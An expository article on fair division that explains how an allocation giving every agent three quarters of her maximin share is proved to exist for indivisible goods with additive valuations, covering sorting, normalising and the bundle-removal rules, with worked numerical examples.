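# Approximate maximin-share allocation of indivisible goods: the 3/4 guarantee and how it is proved

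## The maximin share and what a fraction of it promises

Fair division is the branch of economics and computer science that studies how to split resources among people who value them differently. Its mathematical study dates to the 1940s, when Hugo Steinhaus asked how to cut a cake so that each of several people receives a fair piece. A cake can be cut anywhere, but each house, car or painting in an estate has to go whole to one heir, so rules that work for cake fail for these goods.

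The maximin share is a fairness benchmark for dividing indivisible goods. A person's maximin share is the most she could secure if she sorted all the goods into as many bundles as there are people and then received the bundle she values least. It is sometimes impossible to give everyone that much, so researchers ask what fraction of it everyone can always have. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* (Ghodsi et al., 2017) proved that three quarters is always possible. *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations* (Huang and Zhou, 2025) has since raised the figure to 7/9.

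### Agents, goods and values

An instance of the problem consists of n agents, a set M of m goods, and each agent's values for the goods. An allocation splits M into n bundles (sets of goods), some possibly empty, and gives one to each agent. Agent i assigns a nonnegative value vᵢ(g) to each good g. Valuations are additive, meaning that her value vᵢ(S) for a bundle S is the sum of her values for the goods in S.

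No money changes hands, so nobody can be paid to make up for a poor bundle. Bouveret and Lemaître (2014), in *Characterizing Conflicts in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, add that a neutral arbitrator (or a computer) decides the whole allocation in one step, based only on the agents' preferences.

Additivity is restrictive. In the Harvard lecture notes *Indivisible Goods*, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) point out that a fifth apple usually adds less than the first, and that one sock may be worth nothing without its partner. Additive values can't express either fact, but they are easier for people to state. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang (2018) observe in *Fair Enough* that most people struggle to put values on combinations of goods. Users of Spliddit, a fair-division website that Kurokawa and Procaccia helped to build, divide a fixed pool of points among the individual goods.

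### From the proportional share to the maximin share

Steinhaus's benchmark was the proportional share, vᵢ(M)/n, which is an agent's value for all the goods divided by the number of agents. No fair threshold can sensibly be higher. Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* that if all agents had the same valuation, the values of their bundles would add up to v(M), so the bundles could not all be worth more than v(M)/n.

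Even the proportional share cannot always be guaranteed when goods are indivisible. If two agents each value a single good at 10, both have a proportional share of 5, but one will get the good and the other will get nothing. No positive fraction of the proportional share can be guaranteed either, because the second agent still has zero. For some positive fraction of a benchmark to be achievable in every instance, the benchmark itself must be lower when the goods cannot be shared out evenly enough.

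Budish (2011) proposed the maximin share as a benchmark in *The Combinatorial Assignment Problem*, while studying how to assign course schedules to students, and built on earlier ideas of Hervé Moulin. A 2008 draft of the article gives two interpretations. In the first, the agent divides the goods and hostile opponents pick their bundles before she does. In the second, she knows the goods and her own tastes but not anyone else's, and asks what she could count on from behind this "thin veil of ignorance". Bouveret and Lemaître, who restated the idea for additive valuations, describe it as the game "I cut, I choose last".

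As a formula, agent i's maximin share, or MMS, is

MMSᵢ = max over (B₁, …, Bₙ) of min { vᵢ(B₁), …, vᵢ(Bₙ) },

where the maximum runs over all ways of dividing M into n bundles. A division that attains it is an MMS partition for agent i: all n of its bundles are worth at least MMSᵢ to her. The other agents enter the formula only through their number. Their tastes play no part.

The maximin share never exceeds the proportional share. In any division of the goods into n bundles, agent i's values for the bundles add up to vᵢ(M), so the least valuable bundle is worth at most the average, vᵢ(M)/n. The two shares are equal exactly when she can divide the goods into n bundles of equal value.

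Suppose there are three agents, and one of them values six goods at 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The total is 21, so her proportional share is 7. She can pair 6 with 1, 5 with 2, and 4 with 3 to make three bundles worth 7 each, so her maximin share is also 7.

Suppose there are two agents, and one of them values three goods at 10, 1 and 1. Her proportional share is half the total, or 6. The best she can do when dividing the goods into two bundles is to put the large good in one and both small goods in the other, so her maximin share is 2, a third of her proportional share. With two agents and only one good, each agent's maximin share is 0 because one bundle must be empty, so giving the good to either agent gives both their maximin share.

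### When everyone can have the full share

If all agents have the same valuation, they also have the same maximin share, and every bundle in an MMS partition is worth at least that share to each of them. The arbitrator can therefore give each agent any one of the bundles.

Two agents with different valuations can use cut and choose, the old method for sharing a cake. Agent 1 divides the goods according to one of her MMS partitions, agent 2 takes the bundle she prefers, and agent 1 keeps the other. Agent 1 is safe because both bundles are worth at least her share. Agent 2 is safe for another reason: her values for the two bundles add up to v₂(M), so the better one is worth at least half of that, which is her proportional share and hence at least her maximin share. An instance from Bouveret and Lemaître shows the method at work:

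| | a | b | c | d | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Agent 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Agent 1 cuts the goods into {a, c}, worth 13 to her, and {b, d}, worth 12. Agent 2 values these bundles at 11 and 14 and takes the second, so agent 1 gets the bundle she values at 13.

The same reasoning applies to n agents when all but one have the same valuation. The agents who share a valuation agree on an MMS partition, the other agent picks a bundle first, and each bundle left is worth at least their MMS to the remaining agents.

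With three agents who all differ, both arguments fail. An MMS partition for agent 1 can contain bundles that are nearly worthless to the others, so there is no common partition to hand out. In cut and choose, the averaging argument protects only the agent who chooses first. Consider nine goods that agent 1 values at 1 each, while agents 2 and 3 value the first three at 1 each and the other six at 0. Agent 1's maximin share is 3 and the others' is 1. If agent 1 cuts the goods into three consecutive triples, which is an MMS partition for her, agent 2 takes the first triple and agent 3 must pick between two bundles worth 0 to her. So this version of cut and choose cannot guarantee the second chooser any positive fraction of her share. Yet everyone gets at least her full share if the first good goes to agent 2, the second to agent 3 and the remaining seven to agent 1.

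When agents 2 and 3 both want the same bundle and no other, an obvious repair is to give agent 1 one of the two unpopular bundles and have agents 2 and 3 split everything that remains. *Achieving Proportionality up to the Maximin Item with Indivisible Goods* (2020) uses this move to satisfy three agents under a different fairness criterion. The move can fail for maximin shares because an unpopular bundle may still contain goods that someone else needs. Suppose agent 2 values six goods at 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1. Her maximin share is 6, since she can make three bundles that each contain a 5 and a 1. If agent 1 takes the three small goods, the rest are worth 15 to agent 2, which is more than two full shares, but any split into two bundles leaves one worth at most 5. Giving agent 1 a different unpopular bundle may work in a particular instance, but no method works in all of them, because Kurokawa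 and colleagues found instances, for any number of agents from three upwards, in which no allocation gives everyone the full share.

### What three quarters promises

For a number α between 0 and 1, an α-MMS allocation gives every agent i a bundle worth at least α · MMSᵢ by her own valuation. Here is an instance from Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, a survey of the field:

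| | a | b | c | d | e | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If agent 1 gets {c, d}, agent 2 gets {b, e} and agent 3 gets {a}, then agents 2 and 3 receive 12 and 20, far above their shares, but agent 1 receives only 4 out of 6. An allocation is rated by the smallest fraction of their own share that any agent receives, so this one is 2/3-MMS. It falls short of 3/4-MMS, which requires agent 1 to receive at least 4.5. If agents 1 and 2 swap goods c and e, agent 1 rises to 8, agent 2 still has 10, and all three have at least their full shares.

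The 3/4 guarantee is that every instance with additive valuations, for any number of agents, has an allocation that gives each agent at least three quarters of her own maximin share. It doesn't require comparing values between agents. If an agent multiplies all her values by 100, her maximin share is also multiplied by 100, so the same bundles satisfy her.

The 3/4 guarantee is weaker than "three quarters of a fair share" may sound. The agent with values 10, 1 and 1 has a maximin share of 2, so she is guaranteed 1.5, a quarter of her proportional share. (She actually gets at least 2, as no bundle is worth 1.5 to her.) The guarantee also doesn't rule out envy. She may receive the two small goods while the other agent gets a good she values five times as much, and she still has her full maximin share. Budish accepts this feature of the benchmark and calls it "somewhat pessimistic": when two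 agents divide a diamond and a rock, the one who gets the rock has received her maximin share.

An agent whose maximin share is zero gets no protection, and every agent's share is zero when there are fewer goods than agents. Kurokawa and colleagues note, however, that if all goods have positive value, an allocation that gives each agent at least a positive fraction, however small, of their maximin share leaves someone with nothing only when every possible allocation would.

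The 3/4 guarantee holds even for the worst instances, and most instances allow more. Bouveret and Lemaître generated a thousand random instances for each of many combinations of three to five agents and up to eleven goods, and every instance had an allocation that gave all agents their full shares. In *Approximation Algorithms for Computing Maximin Share Allocations*, Amanatidis, Markakis and colleagues (2018) proved that such an allocation exists with high probability when the values are drawn independently at random from the interval between 0 and 1. An arbitrator dividing an ordinary estate can therefore often do better than 3/4. The guarantee matters when no better allocation exists or nobody can find one.

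### The order of the proof

The proof of the 3/4 guarantee is also a procedure for finding the allocation. It first replaces the agents' values with new ones under which all agents rank the goods in the same order, and rescales them so that every agent has the same benchmark. Any allocation of this new instance can be converted into an allocation of the original instance that is at least as good for every agent.

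Next, if a single good, or a particular set of two or three, is worth at least three quarters of an agent's share to her, she takes it and leaves. The sets must be chosen carefully, because removing the wrong goods can hurt the agents who stay, as removing the three small goods hurt agent 2. Once no such agent is left, every remaining good is small compared with a share.

The arbitrator then adds goods to a bag one at a time until some agent calls "stop" and takes it, and starts a new bag for the agents who remain. Heidari and colleagues compare this stage to the moving-knife method for dividing a cake. Before the last good went in, every remaining agent valued the bag at less than the promised fraction of her maximin share, so the finished bag can exceed that fraction by no more than the value of that good. The main task of the proof is to show that these excesses stay small enough for the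 goods to last until every agent has a bag.

The last step is to check that each agent's bundle is worth at least three quarters of her maximin share, even though that share is hard to compute exactly and the procedure may have had to use an estimate of it.

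## Giving all agents the same ranking and the same scale

The proof is easier to follow when all agents rank the goods alike, because the two most valuable goods are then the same for everyone. Real agents rank the goods differently, so the arbitrator plans an allocation with substitute values and converts it at the end. Bouveret and Lemaître proved that this works for the full maximin share. Barman and Krishnamurthy extended the proof to any fraction of that share in *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017).

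### Sorting the values

An instance is ordered if the goods can be numbered from 1 to m so that vᵢ(1) ≥ vᵢ(2) ≥ … ≥ vᵢ(m) for every agent i. The agents then rank the goods the same way but may value them differently. For example, one agent may value good 1 slightly more than good 2, while another values it ten times as much as good 2.

The arbitrator converts any instance into an ordered one by sorting each agent's m values from high to low and using the jth largest as her value for position j. *Fair Division via Resource Augmentation* (2025) calls the positions "virtual goods" because position 1 can stand for a different object for each agent.

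Suppose three heirs value six goods like this:

| | Piano | Car | Painting | Desk | Clock | Rug | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Agents 1 and 3 both like the piano best, but agent 1's second choice is agent 3's last. Agent 2 prefers the car. Sorting each row gives the ordered instance:

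| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The maximin shares are the same in both tables because sorting only renames the goods for each agent. For agent 1, the piano becomes position 1, the painting position 2, the clock position 3 and so on. Each division of the goods into three bundles corresponds to exactly one division of the positions, with the same three values for agent 1. The highest value that the worst bundle can have is therefore the same before and after sorting. Agent 2's renaming is different, but it doesn't affect agent 1's share, which depends only on agent 1's values.

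### Turning positions back into goods

Suppose the arbitrator allocates position 1 to agent 3, positions 2 and 5 to agent 1, and positions 3, 4 and 6 to agent 2. Under the sorted values, these bundles are worth 11 to agent 3, 9 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2, so each agent gets at least its share.

We cannot always give the holder of position j her own jth favourite good. Here, position 4 belongs to agent 2, whose fourth favourite is the piano, but agent 3 has already received the piano for position 1.

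Instead, the arbitrator reads the allocation as a list of turns. The positions come up in order from 1 to m, and the holder of position j picks her favourite among the goods that remain:

| Turn | Agent | Her pick | Its value to her | Her value for the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Piano | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 1 | Painting | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | Car | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | Desk | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Clock | 5 | 2 |
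| 6 | 2 | Rug | 2 | 1 |

Agent 3 ends with 11, the value of her position. Agent 1 ends with 12 instead of 9, and agent 2 with 12 instead of 8.

Nobody can lose in this conversion. When turn j comes, exactly j − 1 goods are gone. Take the agent's j favourite goods in the original instance: at least one of them is still there, and each is worth at least her jth largest value. Her pick is therefore worth at least as much to her as position j. She picks a different good at each of her turns, so she can add up these inequalities. If A′ᵢ is agent i's set of positions, v′ᵢ her sorted valuation and Aᵢ the set of goods she picks, then

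vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ v′ᵢ(A′ᵢ).

If her positions were worth at least α · MMSᵢ, so are her goods, because MMSᵢ is the same number in both instances.

If the agents had taken turns in the ordered instance itself, they would have reproduced the allocation of positions exactly, because everyone's favourite remaining position is always the next one. In a companion paper, *Efficiency and Sequenceability in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Additive Preferences* (2016), Bouveret and Lemaître show that every possible allocation can arise from some list of turns only if all agents rank the goods alike. Agents with different rankings can do better than their positions, as agent 2 did when nobody else wanted the car.

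Barman and Krishnamurthy state the inequality for arbitrary thresholds, one for each agent, not just for maximin shares. An allocation that gives every agent her proportional share in the ordered instance therefore also converts into one that does so for the real goods. The conversion requires that each agent be free to pick any remaining good. If a rule allows each agent at most two paintings, for example, her favourite remaining good may be a third painting, which she cannot take. *Maximin Shares Under Cardinality Constraints* (2021) handles such rules by sorting and picking within each category separately.

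### Why ordered instances are the hardest

The turns convert any 3/4-MMS allocation of the ordered counterpart into one for the original instance, so a guarantee proved for ordered instances holds for all instances. If an instance had no 3/4-MMS allocation, its ordered counterpart would have none either, so the search for counterexamples can also be limited to ordered instances.

The reverse does not hold in general for fairness thresholds, since sorting can make it impossible for every agent to reach a threshold that all of them could reach before. Suppose each of three agents has a different favourite among three goods, which she values at 4, and values the other two at 1 each. Each agent's proportional share is 2, and giving each her favourite exceeds it. After sorting, all three agents value position 1 at 4 and the other two positions at 1 each. The two agents who don't get position 1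 can share only the two positions worth 1 each, so at least one of them falls below her proportional share.

Bouveret and Lemaître measured this effect by sorting each of their random instances and testing both versions. Every instance, original or sorted, had an allocation that gave all agents their full maximin shares, so the versions differed only on stricter criteria. With three agents and four goods, 821 of 1,000 original instances had an allocation that gave everyone her proportional share, but only 340 of the sorted ones did. In 318 of the originals and 2 of the sorted versions, there was an allocation in which nobody preferred another agent's bundle.

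Bouveret and Lemaître use sorting to prove that all agents can have their full shares whenever they use the same scoring rule. For example, suppose every agent ranks the m goods and gives m points to her favourite, m − 1 to the next and so on down to 1. Even if their rankings conflict, the agents have all used the same list of numbers, so sorting gives them identical valuations. Agents with identical valuations can always have their full shares, and the turns carry that allocation back to the real goods.

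The rest of the proof uses only ordered instances, in which good 1 is the most valuable to every agent and good m the least.

### Scaling every share to 1

The agents now share a ranking, but their benchmarks still differ. In the example, three quarters of a share is 6 for agent 1, 5.25 for agent 2 and 6.75 for agent 3. Since rescaling an agent's values doesn't change which bundles satisfy her, the arbitrator can divide agent 1's values by 8, agent 2's by 7 and agent 3's by 9. Every share becomes 1, and "worth at least 3/4" becomes the test for everybody. (An agent whose share is 0 cannot be scaled, but an empty bundle meets her guarantee, so she can leave at the start.)

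Each agent's values can be rescaled separately because she is measured against a benchmark set by those same values. Barman and Krishnamurthy contrast this with the Santa Claus problem, where the goal is to maximize the smallest value that any agent receives. There, multiplying one agent's values by 100 can change which allocation is best.

In *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Shares*, Garg and Taki (2019) sort and scale before proving the 3/4 guarantee. After scaling, each bundle in an agent's MMS partition is worth at least 1 to her, but some may be worth more, and the proof has to allow for this. For example, agent 1's scaled goods are worth 3.25 in total, not 3.

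### Shrinking the bundles that are worth too much

Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Simplification and Improvement of MMS Approximation*, remove the surplus, which makes the proof of the 3/4 guarantee much shorter. They call an instance normalised if every agent has a partition into n bundles, each worth exactly 1 to her. To get there, the arbitrator fixes one MMS partition for each agent and divides the value of each good by the value of the bundle that contains it. If good g lies in bundle B of agent i's partition, her new value for it is

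wᵢ(g) = vᵢ(g) / vᵢ(B).

The new values in each bundle of her partition add up to 1, so her total is n and her proportional share is 1. Her maximin share cannot exceed her proportional share, and her partition attains it, so her maximin share is also 1. Every MMS partition under the new values must consist of bundles worth exactly 1, since each of the n bundles is worth at least 1 and together they are worth n.

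One of agent 1's MMS partitions puts goods 1 and 5 together (8 + 2 = 10), goods 2 and 6 (7 + 1 = 8), and goods 3 and 4 (5 + 3 = 8). Her values develop as follows:

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 26 |
| Scaled | 1 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 3.25 |
| Normalised | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 3 |

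Only goods 1 and 5 have changed since the scaling, because only their bundle was worth more than the share.

It may seem risky to plan an allocation around values that an agent doesn't have, but the error always runs in her favour. Every bundle B in her MMS partition is worth at least MMSᵢ to her. Dividing by vᵢ(B) therefore gives at most what dividing by MMSᵢ would give, so wᵢ(g) ≤ vᵢ(g)/MMSᵢ, or

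vᵢ(g) ≥ wᵢ(g) · MMSᵢ.

Summing this inequality over the goods in agent i's bundle Aᵢ gives vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ wᵢ(Aᵢ) · MMSᵢ. If the bundle is worth at least 3/4 by the shrunken values, it is therefore worth at least 3/4 of her maximin share by the true ones. The same allocation works for both sets of values, so no picking is needed.

Using the shrunken values makes the problem slightly harder than necessary, because the procedure may reject bundles that would have been good enough. For example, goods 4, 5 and 6 are worth 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 to agent 1, exactly three quarters of her share, but their normalised values add up to only 0.7.

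*Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods* (Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi, 2021) shrinks values differently. In a bundle worth more than the maximin share, it lowers the values of any chosen goods until the bundle is worth exactly that share. For agent 1, that could mean lowering good 5 from 2 to 0 and leaving good 1 at 8. Her maximin share stays at 8 and no value has gone up, so a guarantee for the lowered values again holds for the true ones.

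### Sorting a second time

After normalising, the agents may no longer rank the goods the same way. Agent 1 valued good 1 above good 2, but her normalised values for them are 0.8 and 0.875, while agents 2 and 3 still rank good 1 first. A different MMS partition for agent 1, with goods 1 and 6 in one bundle and 2 and 5 in another, would have kept the order, but the arbitrator cannot count on finding such a partition. The later stages choose goods by rank, so the arbitrator has to sort each agent's values again. Agent 1's list becomes 0.875, 0.8, 0.625, 0.375, 0.2, 0.125. As before, sorting only renames the goods for her, so she can still divide them into bundles worth exactly 1, and the instance stays normalised.

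In the proof of the 3/4 guarantee, Akrami and colleagues sort, remove the agents who can be satisfied with one, two or three goods, normalise, and sort again. The first sort must come before the removals because they need a common ranking. Normalising must come after them because removals can leave bundles without the exact values that normalising gives them. No further removals are needed after normalising, since it never raises the value of a good relative to an agent's share. Hosseini and colleagues instead normalise first and sort once.

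The arbitrator undoes these steps in reverse order. To undo the second sort, the agents take turns picking their favourite goods according to the normalised values. The resulting allocation doesn't change when the earlier values replace the shrunken ones. The agents who left early then rejoin with the goods they took, and everyone takes turns again, this time using the original values to pick from the piano, the car and the rest. Each agent keeps at least three quarters of her share at every step.

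### What the steps cost

For n agents and m goods, sorting every agent's values takes on the order of n · m · log m operations, and converting the resulting allocation back to the original goods takes only m picks. The procedures of Heidari and colleagues and of Huang and Zhou, which guarantee more than 3/4, still begin with the same reduction to ordered instances.

Scaling and normalising are harder, because the arbitrator has to know each agent's maximin share and, for normalising, a partition that attains it. Finding the share is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which none is known. Bouveret and Lemaître show this with just two agents, using the classic hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with sum 2L splits into two groups with equal sums. If an agent values the goods at these numbers, such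 a split exists exactly when her maximin share is L. Akrami and Garg note in *Breaking the 3/4 Barrier for Approximate Maximin Share* (2023) that normalising is not a polynomial-time step.

The proof that a 3/4-MMS allocation exists holds even if no one can find an agent's best division of the goods in reasonable time. Each agent has a best division because there are only finitely many ways to divide the goods. An arbitrator who needs the actual allocation can run the procedure with a target value in place of each unknown share.

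## Removing an agent with a bundle without harming the others

In an ordered instance, one, two or three goods are often enough to satisfy some agent. The arbitrator can give her those goods and remove her, which leaves a smaller instance with fewer large goods. However, the other agents may need the goods she takes.

Suppose there are two agents, and agent 2 values four goods at 5, 5, 1 and 1. Her maximin share is 6, because she can pair each large good with a small one. If agent 1 leaves with both large goods, agent 2 is left with goods worth only 2 to her, a third of her share. If agent 1 leaves with just one large good, agent 2 gets goods worth 7 to her.

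### What makes a removal safe

Let MMSⱼ(k, T) be the highest value that agent j can guarantee for the worst bundle when she divides the goods in T into k bundles. At the start, with n agents and the full set of goods M, her share is MMSⱼ(n, M). After another agent leaves with a bundle S, n − 1 agents and the goods M∖S remain, so her share becomes MMSⱼ(n − 1, M∖S).

Giving S to agent i and removing both is a valid reduction for the fraction α if

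vᵢ(S) ≥ α · MMSᵢ(n, M)

and, for every other agent j,

MMSⱼ(n − 1, M∖S) ≥ MMSⱼ(n, M).

A removal is valid if the agent who leaves gets at least α times her share and nobody else's share falls. In the example, agent 2's share falls from 6 to 2 if the departing agent takes both large goods, so that removal is not valid for any α. If the departing agent takes only one, agent 2's share rises to 7.

Valid reductions don't weaken the final guarantee. Call an instance irreducible if none of the arbitrator's reduction rules applies to it, and suppose that every irreducible instance has an α-MMS allocation. Then every instance has one, by induction on the number of agents. A single agent can take all the goods. With n agents, either the instance is irreducible and there is nothing to prove, or some agent i can leave with a bundle S. The smaller instance has n − 1 agents, so by induction it has an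 α-MMS allocation, which gives each agent j at least

α · MMSⱼ(n − 1, M∖S) ≥ α · MMSⱼ(n, M).

Adding agent i with her bundle S gives an α-MMS allocation of the original instance.

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* introduced this argument for bundles of any size, while earlier proofs had removed only single goods. Its procedure still handled the large goods in a long stage that sorted the agents into three clusters and matched goods to them. Garg and Taki replaced that stage with four short rules.

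Shares are hard to compute, but the arbitrator doesn't have to recompute them after each removal, because Huang and Zhou state the condition on the other agents in terms of fixed thresholds. If an agent could divide the goods into k bundles that each met her threshold before the removal, she must be able to divide the remaining goods into k − 1 such bundles afterwards. The arbitrator can use each agent's original share, scaled to 1, as her threshold throughout, so the bundle an agent leaves with must always be worth at least 3/4 to her.

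### Three rules that rely on counting

In the rules below, n is the current number of agents, and the goods carry their current ranks, with good 1 the most valuable.

| Rule | Bundle on offer |
|---|---|
| Single good | {1} |
| Middle pair | {n, n+1} |
| Triple | {2n−1, 2n, 2n+1} |
| Uneven pair | {1, 2n+1} |

If some agent values the bundle at 3/4 or more, she takes it and leaves. If several do, the arbitrator may choose any of them. The agent who leaves has enough, so the proofs only have to show that removing her and the bundle doesn't harm the agents who stay. Each proof takes one of these agents and one of her MMS partitions, and turns the partition into n − 1 bundles of the remaining goods, each still worth at least her share.

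Removing one agent with good 1 does not lower any other agent's maximin share. Good 1 lies in one of the n bundles of a remaining agent's partition. She can break up that bundle and add its leftover goods to any of the other n − 1 bundles, each of which was already worth at least her share. The same argument works for any single good, even if the agents rank the goods differently. The rule uses good 1 because it is the most likely to satisfy someone.

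**The middle pair.** The agent's partition spreads the first n + 1 goods over n bundles, so by the pigeonhole principle some bundle T contains two of them, g and h, with g the more valuable. Then g has rank n or better, and h has rank n + 1 or better.

The agent now moves goods n and n + 1 into T. If T does not contain good n + 1, she swaps h for it. If T then does not contain good n, she swaps g for it. In each swap, the other bundle loses a good and gains one at least as valuable, so only T can lose value. She then removes goods n and n + 1 and distributes the rest of T among the other bundles. This leaves n − 1 bundles that together contain every good except n and n + 1, and each is worth at least her share.

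Suppose there are three agents, and one who stays values six goods at 8, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Her share is 8. The middle pair is {3, 4}, and the bundle T in her partition is {2, 3}:

| | Bundle 1 | Bundle T | Bundle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS partition | {1}, worth 8 | {2, 3}, worth 9 | {4, 5, 6}, worth 9 |
| After swapping goods 3 and 4 | {1}, worth 8 | {2, 4}, worth 8 | {3, 5, 6}, worth 10 |
| After swapping goods 2 and 3 | {1}, worth 8 | {3, 4}, worth 7 | {2, 5, 6}, worth 11 |

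After another agent leaves with goods 3 and 4, she still has two bundles worth 8 and 11. The order of the swaps matters. Swapping goods 2 and 3 first would have changed nothing, because both were in T. Swapping goods 3 and 4 next would then have left T as {2, 4} instead of {3, 4}, the pair that the other agent took.

**The triple.** Some bundle T holds at least three of the first 2n + 1 goods, because n bundles with at most two each would hold at most 2n. Call three of them f, g and h, from most to least valuable. Then f is worth at least as much as good 2n − 1, g at least as much as good 2n, and h at least as much as good 2n + 1. The agent brings good 2n + 1 into T in exchange for h, then good 2n in exchange for g, then good 2n − 1 in exchange for f, skipping any good that T already contains. As before, no other bundle loses value. She then removes T and distributes its remaining goods among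 the other bundles.

*Fair Division via Resource Augmentation* states the pattern for bundles of any size. For any whole number k, if there are more than k · n goods, an agent may leave with the k + 1 goods ranked k(n − 1) + 1 to kn + 1. Setting k to 0, 1 and 2 gives the single good, the middle pair and the triple. The proof of the 3/4 guarantee doesn't need larger bundles.

*On Lower Bounds for Maximin Share Guarantees* (Hummel, 2023) gives a more general condition. A bundle B′ dominates a bundle B if each good in B has its own partner in B′ that ranks at least as high. If every agent who stays has an MMS partition with a bundle that dominates B, then one agent can leave with B without lowering any remaining agent's share. The proof makes the same swaps, starting with the least valuable good in B. By the pigeonhole principle, every MMS partition contains a bundle that dominates the middle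 pair and a bundle that dominates the triple.

These rules are safe whatever the bundle is worth to the agents who stay. For example, suppose two agents value three goods at 1 each, so each agent's maximin share is 1. The middle pair {2, 3} is worth 2 to both agents, twice their share. If one agent leaves with that pair, the other can still take the remaining good, which is worth her full share of 1.

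However, the removed goods cannot in general rank any higher. The middle pair for two agents is {2, 3}, and in the example with values 5, 5, 1 and 1, agent 1 did harm by taking goods 1 and 2. Similarly, the triple for three agents starts at good 5, and removing goods 4, 5 and 6 harmed the earlier agent with values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1.

### The uneven pair

The proof that goods 1 and 2n + 1 can be removed together depends on their values, because counting goods is not enough. By the pigeonhole principle, some bundle in an agent's partition contains at least three of the first 2n + 1 goods, but good 1 may be in a bundle by itself.

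Suppose that two goods are together worth at most 1, a full share, to an agent who stays. If both lie in the same bundle of her MMS partition, she drops that bundle and adds its other goods to the remaining n − 1 bundles, each still worth at least 1. If they lie in different bundles, those two bundles are together worth at least 2, so their other goods are worth at least 2 − 1 = 1, and she merges these into one bundle. With the n − 2 untouched bundles, she again has n − 1 bundles worth at least 1 each.

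For example, the agent who values the four goods at 5, 5, 1 and 1 may have divided them into {1, 4} and {2, 3}. If the other agent leaves with goods 1 and 3, which are together worth exactly one share to her, she can merge goods 2 and 4 into a bundle worth 6. Akrami and Garg prove that this works for the removal of any two goods that are together worth at most one share to the remaining agent, whatever their ranks.

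Merging does not work for three goods, even if they are worth little. In that agent's example, the three small goods are together worth only half a share, but they lie in three different bundles, and she cannot turn what is left of those bundles into two that are each worth a share.

To use merging for goods 1 and 2n + 1, the arbitrator has to know that they are worth at most 1 together. If nobody accepts the single good, good 1 is worth less than 3/4 to everyone. If nobody accepts the triple, its three goods are together worth less than 3/4 to everyone, and good 2n + 1 is the least valuable of the three, so it is worth less than 1/4. Together,

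vⱼ(1) + vⱼ(2n+1) < 3/4 + 1/4 = 1,

and the uneven pair can safely go to any agent who values it at 3/4 or more.

The arbitrator must test both the single good and the triple before giving away the uneven pair. Suppose there are two agents, and the one who stays values six goods at 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so her maximin share is 5. The triple {3, 4, 5} is worth 3 to her, less than three quarters of her share, but good 1 alone would satisfy her. If the arbitrator skips the single-good test and the other agent leaves with the uneven pair {1, 5}, the remaining four goods are worth 4 to her, which is less than her share.

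Skipping the test of the triple can also harm a remaining agent. Suppose there are three agents, and one of them values eight goods at 11, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. Her share is 15, since she can put the 11 and the 4 in one bundle and three 5s in each of the other two. Three quarters of that is 11.25, so good 1 is not enough for her, but the triple {5, 6, 7} is worth 15. If another agent leaves with the uneven pair {1, 7}, the remaining goods are worth 29 to her. Two bundles cannot both reach 15, so her share falls to 14.

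Of the four rules, only the uneven pair limits α. For general α, the same tests show that good 1 is worth less than α and good 2n + 1 less than α/3, so together they are worth less than 4α/3. This bound is at most 1 only if α is at most 3/4. Akrami and colleagues note that for larger α the merged bundle may be worth too little. Later procedures, such as that of Heidari and colleagues, accept removals that slightly lower other agents' shares.

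### Why every removal calls for new tests

When an agent leaves, n falls by one and the remaining goods move up to fill the gaps in the ranking. The rules then offer different bundles. With five agents, the bundles change as follows, if the goods keep their old numbers:

| | Single good | Middle pair | Triple | Uneven pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 1 | 5, 6 | 9, 10, 11 | 1, 11 |
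| After removing the single good | 2 | 5, 6 | 8, 9, 10 | 2, 10 |
| After removing the middle pair | 1 | 4, 7 | 9, 10, 11 | 1, 11 |
| After removing the triple | 1 | 4, 5 | 7, 8, 12 | 1, 12 |
| After removing the uneven pair | 2 | 5, 6 | 8, 9, 10 | 2, 10 |

A rule that failed before a removal can succeed after it. With five agents, for instance, removing the triple changes the middle pair from {5, 6} to {4, 5}, which is worth at least as much to everyone. Suppose now that three agents all value ten goods at 7, 7, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Their share is 12, since they can make the bundles 7 + 3 + 2, 7 + 3 + 2 and 4 + 4 + 3 + 1, so an agent needs a bundle worth at least 9 to leave. Good 1 is worth 7 and the middle pair is worth 4 + 4 = 8, so neither is enough. The triple is worth 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so one agent leaves with it. With two agents left, the middle pair is the second and third goods,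 worth 7 + 4 = 11, so another agent can leave.

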